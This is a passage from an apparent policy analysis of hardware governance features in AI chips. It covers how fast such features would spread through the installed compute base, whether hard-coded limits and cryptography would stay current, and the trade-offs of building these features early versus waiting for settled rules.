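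share with the feature ≈ 1 − *g*^(−*t*)

According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth is already close to that, at 2.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* had earlier put average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. The table also includes a slower rate of 1.5-fold a year, in case demand weakens.

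| Years after the first sale | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 56% | 84% | 91% |
| 3 | 70% | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 80% | 97% | 99% |

At the latest growth rate, chips with the feature would supply 90% of computing power after two and a half years, so CNAS's figure of four years looks cautious. Retiring old chips would shorten the transition further.

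The formula overstates the share because it assumes that every new chip has the feature from the first day, while manufacturers keep selling old designs. If only a quarter of new computing power had the feature in the first year, half in the second, three quarters in the third and all of it in the fourth, the share after four years would be 84% instead of 97%. If companies that supply a fifth of new computing power never adopted the feature, the share could never pass 80%. Four years is a reasonable allowance once these delays are included.

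NVIDIA's Hopper generation is an example of this kind of turnover. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts 460,904 Hopper GPUs in the clusters it tracks, against 41,208 of the older A100s. Hopper therefore makes up 92% of the GPUs in those two generations, about four years after the H100 came out. But companies bought Hopper voluntarily because it was much faster. A governance feature would spread as quickly only if it came with the fastest chips.

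The share can also be high while many old chips remain, because their number falls only as they wear out. The 10,000 H100s that could exceed 10^25 operations in about a month are 0.05% of the estimated 20.2 million AI chips. The calculation is therefore more encouraging for rules that apply to most of the industry, such as reporting duties, than for a ban that one hidden site could break.

### Will the rule still fit when the chip ships?

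A feature that designers start in 2027 might ship between 2028 and 2031 and stay in use well into the 2030s. The rule it enforces could be out of date by then.

Limits on links between chips are especially vulnerable to advances in training across distant sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. But the model was small. Training ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. The largest developers are still building bigger sites, and the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Link limits could therefore remain useful against the largest training runs for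 some years, but a designer starting now can't count on it.

A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10^25 operations in 2027 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 by 2032 to have the same effect. A chip can be updated with the new limit if it reads the limit from a signed message, but not if the limit is built into its circuits. Operations may also be the wrong thing to count. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a rule based only on operation counts would have missed much of the improvement. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a meter for training runs wouldn't count.

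Cryptography built into the circuits may not last either. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could break, and owners could then forge licences. If a method fails, fixed circuits have to be replaced, so Petrie wants some of the security blocks to be quantum-resistant. Caliptra's second version already includes a quantum-resistant signature scheme, and in November 2026 the NSA published a list of post-quantum questions for buyers to ask vendors. But PQShield, which sells post-quantum security, says the newer methods are particularly susceptible to side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a key from signs such as a chip's power use.

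All these rules also depend on a few countries making nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari expects the leverage this gives them to weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are guesses, but they are uncomfortably close to the 2032–2035 finish that CNAS's estimate implies. China is still some way behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But a country can escape a chip-based rule without matching the leaders if it has enough of its own chips for whatever the rule forbids.

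Chip design is also spreading to more companies. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. A regulator who had dealt only with NVIDIA would have missed them. A shared design such as Caliptra would help, since Google and NVIDIA were both among its founders.

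### Building early or waiting for a settled rule

CNAS favours building the features early because governments do not have to use them immediately. Ansari warns against laws that depend on mechanisms nobody has built, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Ansari would have governments fund the research first. The two positions are largely compatible, because a government can fund a prototype, or promise easier exports to companies that build one, without requiring the features in every chip.

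Under the installed-base formula, the share of chips with the feature grows equally fast whenever the first one ships, but the stock of chips without it keeps growing until then. At 2.5-fold growth, a two-year delay would leave about six times as much computing power permanently outside the rule. Building too early, however, can cause harm beyond the financial cost if it leaves a whole generation of chips with an unfixable flaw or an unused off-switch for attackers to target.

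Designers don't need to treat all the functions alike. A fast way to sign a fresh message, a protected counter and replaceable cryptography would serve many possible rules, and none of them lets an outsider stop a chip. Customers might want some of them even without such rules. O'Gara and colleagues note that verifying which chips are connected could also help protect a company's models from theft. There is a good case for putting these functions into the next available design and keeping the limits and lists of approved signers in firmware that authorized parties can update.

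The connection that stops the main processor is harder to justify before it has a rule to enforce. Without it, a government that later wanted licences would have to rely on firmware or wait perhaps two to four years for another design cycle. Someone who expects a dangerous leap in AI before 2030 may find that wait unacceptable. The wait seems tolerable for export control, where a missing chip mainly needs to give investigators a lead.
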